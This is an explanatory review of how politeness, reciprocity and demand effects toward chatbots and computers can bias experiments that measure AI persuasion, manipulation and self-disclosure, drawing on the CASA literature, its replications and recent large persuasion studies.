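# How social responses to chatbots can bias studies of persuasion, manipulation and self-disclosure

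## What chatbot studies measure and how social responses can distort it

To measure how much a chatbot influences people, researchers usually let people talk to one and then ask them questions or offer them a choice. Current chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold an open conversation. Much of the research concerns persuasion, which is influence that changes a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation, which is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Related studies examine self-disclosure, which is what people tell another party about themselves.

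People often treat machines as they would treat other people. They may be polite to a computer, return its favours and confidences, or blame it when things go badly. Psychologists call such behaviour a social response. Social responses matter in chatbot studies because most of the evidence consists of what people say or do within minutes of a conversation, and people can be polite by giving answers that do not quite match their opinions.

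### The standard persuasion experiment

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, participants answer a question about their attitude, talk with a chatbot, and answer the same question again. The researchers compare their answers with those of a control group, which is randomly assigned not to get the treatment. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) observe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most of the field defines persuasion as a short-term change between two questionnaires.

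Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied the pattern on an unusually large scale, with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 42,357 people. Some people took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. All the participants were UK adults who signed up through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies.

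After a short writing test and a consent form saying they might talk to an AI model, each participant got one policy at random, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if this made food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants answered three questions about their policy on scales from 0 to 100: whether they opposed or supported it, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score so that a high number always meant agreement. Participants also explained their view in a text box.

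Participants were then randomly assigned to a conversation. Most talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position on the policy without revealing that aim. The instructions specified one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts. In the control group, most people chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as dogs, cats, printed books or iPhones. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could stay for up to ten. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again. They then rated the conversation, for instance on whether they had enjoyed it and felt understood.

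The persuasive effect is the difference between the two arms' average answers after the conversation, adjusted for where each person started. It averaged 9.4 points on the 100-point scale across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. A 200-word message from the model GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.94 points further. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as they could. When the researchers contacted people who had talked with GPT-4o again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The researchers attribute the pattern to information, since people moved further when a model made more checkable claims in a conversation.

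In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same design with newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, again with a control chat on a neutral topic. In their first two studies, the AI persuaders moved people by 13.9 points.

### How researchers measure manipulation and self-disclosure

Manipulation is harder to measure than persuasion because it is defined by how the influence works as well as whether it works. Many researchers still ask people the same question before and after the conversation, but give the chatbot a hidden aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) recorded people's beliefs straight after manipulative conversations, and it leaves open whether the shift was a lasting change of mind or "transient compliance".

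Another method is to ask people whether they felt manipulated. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had participants rate statements such as "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me", separately from how warmly they felt towards the chatbot. These ratings measure only perceived manipulation, since people can't report tactics they missed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind evaluation that also measures participants' offers to act or give up money, and counts the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages.

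Studies of self-disclosure mostly record behaviour. Researchers count the personal questions a participant answers or the words they write, or have independent readers judge how intimate the answers are. Some studies only ask people how willing they would be to disclose personal information. Under the norm of reciprocity, people return help, favours and confidences, so a participant may confide in a chatbot because the chatbot "confided" first. A researcher may then mistake the longer answer for a sign of trust or of indifference to privacy, even if the word count is accurate.

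### Measurement validity and the theory of computers as social actors

Measurement validity is the degree to which a recorded number reflects what researchers say it measures. A precise result can still lack validity. In a study with tens of thousands of participants, careless clicks and slips of the slider average out, which shrinks the margin of error, but a habit that pushes most people's answers the same way biases the result as much as it would in a small study. A very large study can therefore produce a precise estimate of a mixture of persuasion and politeness. Validity also depends on the claim being made. The 9.4 points in the 2025 experiments are a good measure of how people answer just after talking to a chatbot, but they may not be as good a measure of what those people believe.

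The main reason to expect people to be polite to machines is the "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places. They reported, for example, that people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. In their account, people respond socially even when they know that a computer is not human and has no feelings. They mostly do so without noticing and can suppress the habit only with effort, so a participant's sincere denial of having been polite does not rule it out. Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone has this habit, including experts, and that plain text on ordinary equipment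 is enough to trigger it. That is a very strong claim to base on evidence from the machines of the 1990s, and it needs separate testing on fluent language models.

### Reporting bias, social mechanism and generalisation gap

Social responses can affect a study in several ways, and only some of them make the recorded number wrong. One that does is reporting bias, in which a participant's answer changes without a matching change in belief. Suppose a woman rates a high-speed rail line at 40 out of 100. A chatbot spends ten minutes patiently answering her objections and thanks her for raising them. Her opinion hasn't changed, but leaving the slider at exactly 40 would feel like a snub, so she moves it to 48. Asking her about it may not reveal the bias, because she might sincerely say that the chatbot had made some fair points and that she had changed her mind a little. Her opinion shows only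 in what she does elsewhere, such as how she answers a stranger the following week or which candidate she supports when the line becomes a local issue.

Suppose a man who opposes lifting the limit on child benefits discusses it with a chatbot. He finds the chatbot funny and considerate, comes to like it, and gives its claims a benefit of the doubt that he would never give a leaflet. By the end he supports the change, and a month later he still does. His liking for the chatbot is a social mechanism, meaning a social response that changes a belief or an action. Subtracting his shift as "mere politeness" would make the measurement less accurate, because liking is part of how the chatbot persuades.

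His case can still mislead a researcher about the cause. A researcher who credits the quality of the arguments would have the wrong explanation for a correctly measured effect. Wardle and colleagues make this criticism of current experiments, most of which do not measure beforehand how participants see the chatbot. They suggest that effects researchers attribute to arguments may depend on that perception. The criticism also applies to the information account of Hackenburg and colleagues, though less than to most, because they assigned the eight approaches at random and participants' prior feelings about chatbots should therefore be spread evenly across them. The approaches themselves could still have made the chatbot more or less likeable.

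A generalisation gap is the difference between the size of a real effect in a study and its size in ordinary use. For example, if a chatbot genuinely convinces a participant about carbon emissions in a conversation that she was paid to have and would never have started at home, her answer is accurate but gives little evidence about people who use a chatbot to plan dinner. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, and that such conversations are rare in everyday use.

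Politeness can also affect the results. In the 2025 experiments, participants earned their fixed fee after two turns, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people were engaged, but some may also have felt it was rude to leave a partner who kept asking them questions. If the extra turns contained the arguments that convinced them, politeness helped produce the persuasion that the study measured. At home, the same people might close the window sooner, and the effect would be smaller even if everyone in the study had answered truthfully.

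### What a control arm removes and what it leaves

For any one participant, the recorded change is a sum:

recorded change = real change + social response in answering + demand effect + noise

Real change is any change in what the person believes, whatever the cause, so it includes all of the shift in the man who changed his mind because he liked the chatbot. Social response in answering is the part of an answer that comes from courtesy or a similar habit, like the woman's eight points. A demand effect is a change in answers or behaviour because participants guess what the researcher expects. Noise is random variation. Reporting bias covers both the social response in answering and the demand effect. The generalisation gap has no term because it concerns what would happen outside the study.

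Adding real change and politeness together is a simplification. Politeness probably shrinks as real change grows, because someone the argument has fully convinced has no agreement left to feign. Scores also have a ceiling, so a person who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. The sum is still good enough to show what a control arm does.

Demand effects and politeness are easy to confuse because both make people agree. A polite participant wants to oblige the chatbot, whereas demand effects arise when the participant wants to oblige the researchers. People who answer a question about net zero, hear an argument for it and then get the same question again can guess what the study is about. Some researchers therefore try to hide the target. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, asked people whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and included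 questions about social media and climate change as distractors. After the conversation, however, it repeated the feminism question and asked participants to reconsider it "given your conversation/reflection exercise", which could have revealed the study's purpose to those who had missed it. Other researchers vary what participants know about the chatbot's aims to see how much their answers change.

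Researchers subtract the control arm's average from the treatment arm's, which cancels every term that is equal in both arms but leaves any that occurs in only one. They can't tell from the final figure which term produced it. The table uses invented numbers for two outcomes in one imaginary experiment, in which the treatment chatbot argues for a policy and the control chatbot talks about dogs.

| Invented numbers | Persuasive chat | Control chat about dogs | Difference |
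|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating of the chatbot (0–100)** | | | |
| Honest rating | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Politeness | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Recorded rating | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| **Change in agreement with the policy (points)** | | | |
| Real change | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Politeness that shows up as agreement | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Demand effect | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded change | 12 | 1 | 11 |

People are equally polite about both chatbots, so politeness raises both ratings by eight points and the recorded difference of three is accurate. Comparing the groups doesn't remove the bias from agreement, because participants can be polite to the persuasive chatbot by agreeing with it about the policy, while the control chatbot argued for nothing they could agree with. The comparison removes only part of the demand effect. In this example, being asked the question again raises both groups' answers by a point, but only the people who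 heard the argument know which answer would look like success. The researchers report a change of 11 points, when the real change is 6. A sample ten times as large would give 11 again, with a narrower margin of error.

The control arm in the 2025 experiments has this weakness, but other comparisons in the same data help to limit the possible bias. The most useful is with the static message, which argued for the same policy but gave readers no partner to be polite to. If people feel no politeness towards a 200-word text, and if the conversation convinced people at least as well as the text and created at least as strong a demand effect, then politeness can explain at most the 2.94 points by which the conversation did better, about a third of GPT-4o's total. The assumption about the text is the weakest. Reeves and Nass would reject it, since they held that people respond socially even to plain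 words on a screen. The comparison also doesn't remove demand effects, because readers of the message could guess the purpose of the study too.

Comparisons between two persuasive chatbots are more reliable than comparisons with a chat about dogs. Both chatbots argue for the same position, so any politeness they elicit equally cancels out. In one such comparison, instructing the chatbot to supply facts worked better than simply instructing it to be persuasive. This result would be suspect if participants had also found the fact-giving chatbot more endearing. Another approach, deep canvassing, had the model ask open questions, listen and validate the person's feelings before arguing. That ought to elicit more courtesy than a stream of statistics, but it did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. This suggests that politeness did not drive the ranking, but the evidence is weak because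 participants might also feel indebted to a chatbot for finding so many facts.

Courtesy could also bias the comparison with human persuaders in the 2026 experiments, where AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. If people are more polite to a person than to a machine, courtesy inflates the debaters' score more than the AI's, and the AI's true lead is larger than 4.6 points.

Some researchers check for social responses by asking how much people liked the chatbot. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 participants rate a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and a control chatbot, and found no significant difference in liking or in how convincing the two seemed. This does not rule out politeness, because a moderate difference could go undetected with so few people. More importantly, politeness could bias the results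 even if people liked both chatbots equally, as in the table, because only one chatbot gave them a position to agree with.

Social responses can also lower the measured result. Wardle and colleagues draw on transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as they might dismiss a naive acquaintance. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one told it. Such a person may report no change on the questionnaire even when an argument has persuaded them. The social term in the sum is then negative, and the study understates the change.

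### Who relies on the numbers

AI developers and regulators use such experiments to judge whether a model is dangerously persuasive. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains, alongside cybersecurity, machine learning research and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category remains in version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its evaluations with human participants, in which people talk to chatbots, as the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation.

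A voluntary European Union code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Regulators therefore need evidence about effects on people to apply this prohibition.

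A developer who wants to know which of two models is more persuasive can compare them directly, and politeness that both models attract will cancel out. A safety threshold concerns how large one model's influence is in absolute terms, so an evaluator has to compare the model with no persuasion at all, and politeness towards the model's argument remains in the measured effect.

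## Politeness when a computer asks for its own evaluation

The claim that people are polite to machines rests largely on an experiment that Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University first published in 1994. They designed it to measure how much courtesy alone changes people's answers. Everyone went through the same session with a computer, so their honest opinions of it should have been equal on average. The researchers varied only where people rated the computer.

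### The original experiment

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) reports the study in full. The participants were Stanford undergraduates with plenty of experience with email and word processing. Each student sat alone at a desktop computer that displayed only text and buttons.

In the first part, the computer acted as a tutor. It displayed twenty facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the student marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had told the students that the computer would pick facts to suit them from a stock of 1,000, but everyone got the same twenty in the same order. The story served only to make the session feel like an exchange. The students then took a multiple-choice test with twelve questions. The computer went through the answers one by one and told every student that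 they had got the same eight right. It also praised its own teaching, in messages saying that its facts had been very useful and it had therefore performed extremely well.

The praise made it clear which answer would be polite. Otherwise the researchers kept the program as impersonal as they could. It used the phrase "this computer" and never "I", did not use the student's name and expressed no feelings.

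Finally, the students rated how well each of about twenty adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "helpful", described the session. One group did this on the computer that had taught them, a second on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. Reeves and Nass describe a first run with 22 people in two groups, and Nass et al. describe a study with 30 people in three groups, so each group had only about ten people.

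Ratings on the same computer averaged 5.6, compared with 4.5 on the other computer. They also varied less, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 2.0 for the typical adjective, compared with 2.5 on the other computer. Ratings on paper were also lower and more varied than those on the same computer. Nass et al. found the same pattern in a second study of 30 people, in which the computer spoke. According to Reeves and Nass, the voice made people no more polite than text had.

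Reeves and Nass took higher and more uniform ratings together as evidence of politeness, and they illustrate why with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Nearly everyone who meets the mayor will tell him he is doing fine, while a pollster who asks the same people about him will hear answers ranging from praise to complaints. Politeness therefore makes answers both more positive and more alike. Higher ratings alone could have meant, for example, that students who stayed in their seats remembered the lesson more fondly. Answers also bunch together near the top of a scale, but an average of 5.6 was close to the middle. The bunching is still only suggestive, because students who had just moved to another machine may have given more scattered answers if they remembered the session less clearly.

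Some of the students might have been trying to spare the programmer's feelings. Reeves and Nass reply that students who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so concern for the programmer should have raised the ratings of both machines equally. When they asked participants afterwards what the study was about, nobody mentioned politeness, which makes a demand effect less likely. Everyone also denied changing an answer to be polite to a computer.

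### The size of the effect, then and now

A gap of 1.1 points means little without knowing how much people's ratings differ anyway. Researchers therefore divide such gaps by the SD and call the result d. A d of 0.2 is small by convention, 0.8 is large, and the typical effect in social psychology is around 0.4. Nass and his colleagues reported a t value of 3.5, which is the gap divided by its standard error, the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people. With ten people in each group, this converts to

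d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.6

If that figure were right, the average student on the same computer would have given a higher rating than about 95% of the students on the other computer. The figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.6.

The estimate is also probably too high. With groups of ten, a difference must be at least about 0.94 SDs to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true effect had been 0.3 SDs, an experiment of this size would usually have missed it, and any significant result in the right direction would have been at least three times too large. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole finding, because the pattern appeared in both the text study and the voice study. More plausibly, some students in the 1990s really were polite to the computer, and the small samples made the effect look larger than it was.

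No one repeated the experiment closely for nearly thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts, facts and test on modern Dell desktops, with 132 people (average age 23) from Radboud University's participant pool in the Netherlands. Seventy-four participants rated the session on the computer that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical computer in the next room. Heyselaar left out the paper group, reasoning that people may simply answer differently on paper.

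Ratings averaged 5.7 in both groups, and d was −0.03. Answers on the same computer were no more alike than answers on the other one, with SDs of 2.2 and 2.1. The uncertainty around d is approximately

±1.96 × √(1/74 + 1/58) ≈ ±0.34

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31. This rules out the original 1.6, and even the bottom of the original's own interval. It doesn't rule out a bias of 0.2 or 0.3. Heyselaar chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, and the same chance of detecting 0.2 would require about 390 people in each group.

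### Phones, websites and robots

Other researchers have used the same experimental design with different machines. In a smartphone version at the University of Würzburg in Germany, 108 people learned facts about Canada from a phone programmed to tell them afterwards that it had prepared them well. They then rated its teaching on that phone, on another laboratory phone or on their own.

In a robot version of the experiment, 107 students at a university of the German armed forces in Munich chatted for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours. The students then rated Pepper aloud, speaking to Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet computer. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this experiment as a failed replication of *Are People Polite to Computers?*

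In the table, a positive number means that people gave kinder ratings when the machine itself asked for them.

| Machine that asked, and alternative | People compared | Difference in SDs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 1990s: same or identical computer | about 20 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Desktop, Heyselaar: same or identical computer | 132 | −0.03 | −0.37 to 0.31 |
| Smartphone: same or another laboratory phone | 72 | 0.15 | −0.31 to 0.62 |
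| Smartphone: same or participant's own phone | 72 | 0.57 | 0.10 to 1.04 |
| Robot, likeability: same or another robot | 72 | 0.41 | −0.07 to 0.88 |
| Robot, likeability: same robot or tablet | 71 | −0.06 | −0.54 to 0.41 |

The newer results are much smaller than the original, but they do not show that politeness is zero. Weighted by precision, the three modern comparisons between a machine and another of its kind average about 0.13 SDs, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The average falls to about 0.04 if the robot experiment's ratings of conversation quality are used instead of its likeability ratings. These averages mix different machines and questions, so they are only a rough guide.

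The only clear difference in the modern rows involves people's own phones, and politeness is only one possible explanation. When people used their own phone to rate the laboratory phone's teaching, the average score was 5.6 out of 10 among those who felt close to their own phone and 7.4 among those who felt less close. The higher score is near the 7.9 given when people rated the teaching on the laboratory phone itself. Participants may have been more honest on a familiar device. They may also have been loyal to their own phone, or seeing it may have made the laboratory phone seem worse.

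In an experiment with 72 people that varied both the website and the computer, changing the website made a significant difference (d = 0.49, with a wide interval from 0.02 to 0.96), but changing the computer did not. This suggests that people may now be polite to the software they use and pay little attention to the computer it runs on. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, describe a similar result from a 1993 experiment by Nass, in which changing the computer's voice affected people's judgements more than changing the computer itself. If people respond mainly to the software, participants may have seen Heyselaar's two identical desktops, which ran the same program in the same typeface, as the same tutor.

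### Why the effect may have faded

Reeves and Nass explain politeness to computers by evolution. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so treating every apparent social partner as human was seldom a mistake. In their view, people still prefer to err in this direction, and a machine that uses words and takes turns is enough to trigger this response. Brains have not evolved noticeably since 1994, so the effect should be as strong now as it was then and should appear at every age.

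Heyselaar's result counts against the prediction about time, and a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, counts against the one about age. It found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29, while older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still responded to computers socially. A student who was 20 in 1994 would now be 52, so the effect seems to persist in roughly the generation in which Nass and his colleagues found it. These comparisons need repeating before they can count as strong evidence, because dividing a sample into several age bands makes it more likely that one of them will differ by chance.

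Heyselaar's own explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s few homes had internet access, and even daily users mostly wrote documents and emails. A computer that taught them, marked their answers and commented on its own performance was strange to them. Heyselaar cites other social responses that fade as people get used to a machine. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. People who chatted repeatedly with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks found it less likeable and believable each time. If novelty is the cause, people may be polite to chatbots now but stop within a generation.

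One weakness of this explanation is that researchers can decide what counts as novel after seeing the result. Heyselaar classes a robot in a 2016 experiment and the voice assistant Alexa in 2020 as novel, but a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as familiar. The Munich experiment fits the theory poorly, because only five of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, yet they showed no clear politeness. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) lent a small robot called Cozmo for three days to 32 people who had never dealt with a social robot. By the third day they saw it as more human-like, the opposite of what we would expect if social responses simply wear off.

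Nientimp and colleagues also tested for courtesy through people's choices rather than their ratings. Participants picked one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that the robot would choose from the remaining two. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other party a real choice. Three days with Cozmo did not make people choose more considerately. But a robot has little use for a pen, so participants may have seen no reason to be considerate. A second study used objects that people judged equally valuable to humans and robots, and considerate choices were more common than in earlier studies. A test designed for interactions between people can therefore miss courtesy towards a machine.

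Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, argue that years of contact with machines have given people separate scripts for dealing with them. In psychology, a script is a remembered routine that guides behaviour in a familiar situation, such as ordering a drink at a bar. In the original theory, people apply their scripts for humans to computers without thinking. Gambino and colleagues propose that people apply their scripts for machines just as thoughtlessly. Someone who has rated hundreds of apps and deliveries may have learned that a blunt rating on a screen offends nobody.

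This explains the age difference as well as the novelty explanation does, since younger people grew up with such requests. It also explains why responses to machines can grow as well as fade. Gambino and colleagues cite a study in which people began with no trust in a smartphone assistant and developed it over two months. The theory's weakness is that almost any result will fit some script. To test it, researchers would have to describe the script for rating a machine before running the experiment, and Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to identify the scripts.

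Heyselaar raises the possibility that people in the new experiments were still polite, but in both rooms, in which case there would be no loss of politeness for novelty or learned scripts to explain. People now take it for granted that computers share data, so a student may have assumed that the tutor would receive whatever they typed in the other room. The experiment detects politeness only as a difference between the two rooms, so equal politeness in both would produce the same null result as none at all.

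The averages are compatible with this idea. Both of Heyselaar's groups averaged 5.7, close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original experiment and well above the honest group's 4.5. The spread of answers in both groups was also closer to that of the original polite group. This is weak evidence, because Dutch participants in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did in the 1990s. A paper questionnaire in a sealed envelope would have been a better test, but Heyselaar dropped the paper group. The smartphone and robot experiments also compared one electronic device with another.

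### Language models

None of these experiments had people talk to a language model and then rate it either in the same chat or on a separate form. FORRT lists no such replication of the 1999 study, but its list is incomplete, since it omits Heyselaar's. This evidence therefore leaves open whether people are polite to a language model that asks for its own evaluation.

The older results are a poor guide to how people evaluate current chatbots. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that the classic experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing. A current chatbot may remember its user and adapt over hundreds of conversations. This gives people a reason for tact that the Stanford students lacked. Someone who expects to use the same assistant tomorrow might hesitate to call it unhelpful,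 for fear of changing how it responds to them.

Theories of social cues give no clear prediction either. Lombard and Xu divide the features that make a machine seem social into primary cues, which can each trigger a social response alone, and weaker secondary cues. They count faces, gestures and human-sounding voices as primary, and language as secondary because its effect depends heavily on style. On this view, a chatbot that speaks should draw more courtesy than one that writes, contrary to what Reeves and Nass found. But Lombard and Xu also hold that responsiveness alone can be enough, and a language model, unlike the scripted tutor, responds to what a person has written.

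The evidence is better on whether people come to like language models for social reasons. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) tested the idea that people prefer company with a personality like their own, in an experiment where 48 people used computers with dominant or submissive styles. It concluded that a few cues were enough to give a computer a personality, and that people responded to it as they would to a similar person.

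*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with language models. In the first two experiments, people chatted with two versions of GPT-4 and knew that both were AI. More anxious people felt closer to a version that imitated an anxious person, and more extroverted people felt closer to one that imitated an extrovert. The correlations were modest, at 0.30 and 0.28. Introverts showed no matching preference for the introverted version, and people on average preferred the calm version to the anxious one.

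The third experiment was the most direct, and the researchers preregistered its main prediction. A hundred people filled in a personality questionnaire, and the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to imitate each person's profile in one 24-turn conversation and its exact opposite in another. Afterwards, people rated statements about both partners, such as whether they had enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. They felt closer to the version that matched them (d = 0.57, interval 0.36 to 0.78), and 64% preferred it.

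Participants may have preferred the matching chatbot partly because it was more pleasant, not only because it was similar to them. It wrote more positive messages than the opposite version, by a full standard deviation, and fewer negative ones. The opposite of an agreeable person is a disagreeable one, so anyone might find that version unpleasant to talk to. The preference was strongest among agreeable and extroverted people, which fits with many participants simply choosing the more pleasant partner. Comparing the matching chatbot with an equally cheerful one that has a different personality would separate the two explanations.

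Whatever its cause, this effect is different from politeness. People rated both chatbots, so any courtesy they showed equally to both cancels out, and the remaining difference in ratings is closer to a real preference. They also wrote more positive messages to the matching version. This liking could become a social mechanism if it made people more willing to accept what the chatbot told them, but Castiello and colleagues did not test this.

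Social responses to chatbots may be weaker than earlier studies suggested. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on brand chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style again made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which improved people's attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. The experiment varied how the chatbot wrote, not who asked for the rating, so it did not directly test politeness.

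### Ratings of trust and convincingness inside the chat

A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking "Did you find me trustworthy?" recreates the condition of the 1994 experiment most prone to politeness bias, in which the computer asked for its own evaluation. Modern results with other machines suggest that the bias is probably well below the original 1.6 SDs, but 0.3 SDs would still matter. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5 points (an invented but realistic figure), 0.3 SDs is almost half a point, which could lift a chatbot's average from just below a developer's target to just above it.

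Most academic studies of persuasion avoid the design most prone to politeness bias, in which the chatbot asks for its own evaluation. Participants instead answer questions on a survey page after the chat has closed. How much this helps depends on whether they see the survey as separate from the chatbot. It usually appears on the same screen minutes later, and participants may assume that the chatbot's makers, or even the chatbot, will receive their answers. The experiment with websites suggests that a visibly separate page may be enough, but the study was small and its result uncertain.

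These experiments also measured politeness only in people's evaluations of the machine. They did not test whether people agree with a machine about taxes or immigration to be polite. A person might willingly call a chatbot tedious and still, out of politeness, report a view slightly closer to the one it argued for, or the reverse. Neither the original result nor the null result with desktop computers can therefore establish whether politeness affected the persuasion experiments.

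People may be even more polite to a human adviser than to a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or impress an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. This makes it more plausible that politeness inflated the human debaters' scores in the 2026 persuasion experiments.

Based on their results, Reeves and Nass made two recommendations that still apply. The computer that demonstrates a product should not also collect the ratings, and testers should ask people to compare two products, because people who are busy comparing are less likely to think about the polite answer. Today, researchers would also need to tell participants, truthfully, that the chatbot will not see their answers. They could measure the bias directly by having the chatbot ask a random half of the participants for their ratings and giving the other half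 a separate form. About 800 participants, a modest number for current persuasion research, would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

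## Self-disclosure to machines

In studies of self-disclosure to computers, people tend to say more about themselves when the computer has first told them something and when they believe that nobody is judging them. But if the computer seems too much like another person, they may also try to make a good impression on it, so a longer answer can be less truthful.

### Returning favours and confidences

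Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how computers could get consumers to disclose personal information. Some people used a computer that only asked questions. Others used one that gave some information about itself before asking, and they revealed more and rated the computer more favourably. The computer called itself "this computer" and described such things as its weight and performance, which must have reminded people that they were talking to a machine. If people revealed more because they were reciprocating, the form of an exchange was enough to prompt them, even with little personal content from the computer.

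Moon found that the order of the questions also affected how much people revealed. In a second experiment, exchanging intimate information changed how consumers behaved in later dealings. Moon later studied whether confiding in a computer also affects whom people blame when things go wrong.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, had already reported a similar pattern with favours. They gave 76 people a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half received very useful information and half received mediocre information. A computer then asked them to help in return by comparing colours on the screen, so that it could build a palette to match human perception. They could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had searched for them, and half on an identical one.

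Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task, 104 seconds compared with 60. Fogg and Nass add that they got more comparisons right, though doing nearly twice as many also gave them more chances to be right. Among people who had received mediocre information, those who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

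Reporting bias can't explain this result, because the extra work was real. Reciprocity was a social mechanism here.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Fogg and Nass report a t value of 14.6 for the number of comparisons, with 19 people in each group. By the conversion used above for the politeness experiment, that gives

d = 14.6 × √(1/19 + 1/19) ≈ 4.7

A difference of 4.7 standard deviations would mean that the two groups barely overlapped. People differ widely in how long they will put up with a tedious task, so the published statistics probably contain an error.

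A later attempt to reproduce the finding failed. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, had psychology students imagine that they had survived a plane crash in the desert and rank seven salvaged items, such as a torch, by usefulness. A computer offered to look up information about the items. For some students, it searched for 22 seconds, returned relevant facts and told them they had scored 47 out of 50. For others, it searched for two seconds, returned trivia such as the poor sales of early torches, and told them they had scored 13. It then asked everyone to rank colours by brightness for its own database.

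Students did about 11 rankings on average, and the computer's helpfulness made no significant difference. But the experiment was a weak test. With 54 people in the analysis, it could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Gerritsen and colleagues had also removed seven students for doing exceptionally many rankings, some of whom may have been motivated by gratitude. Nobody switched computers, so the study did not repeat the comparison that produced the original result. The evidence for reciprocity towards computers is therefore weaker than its frequent mention in the literature suggests.

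### Fear of being judged

People have long been more willing to admit embarrassing things when no interviewer is watching. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reviews research in which people reported more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on forms they filled in alone. A 1996 meta-analysis found that people also disclosed more on computers than by traditional methods. The gap was largest for information that was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. In one survey method, an interviewer reads out the question and the respondent seals a written answer in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, even though they know someone will open the envelope later. The thought of a person judging them at that moment seems to inhibit them.

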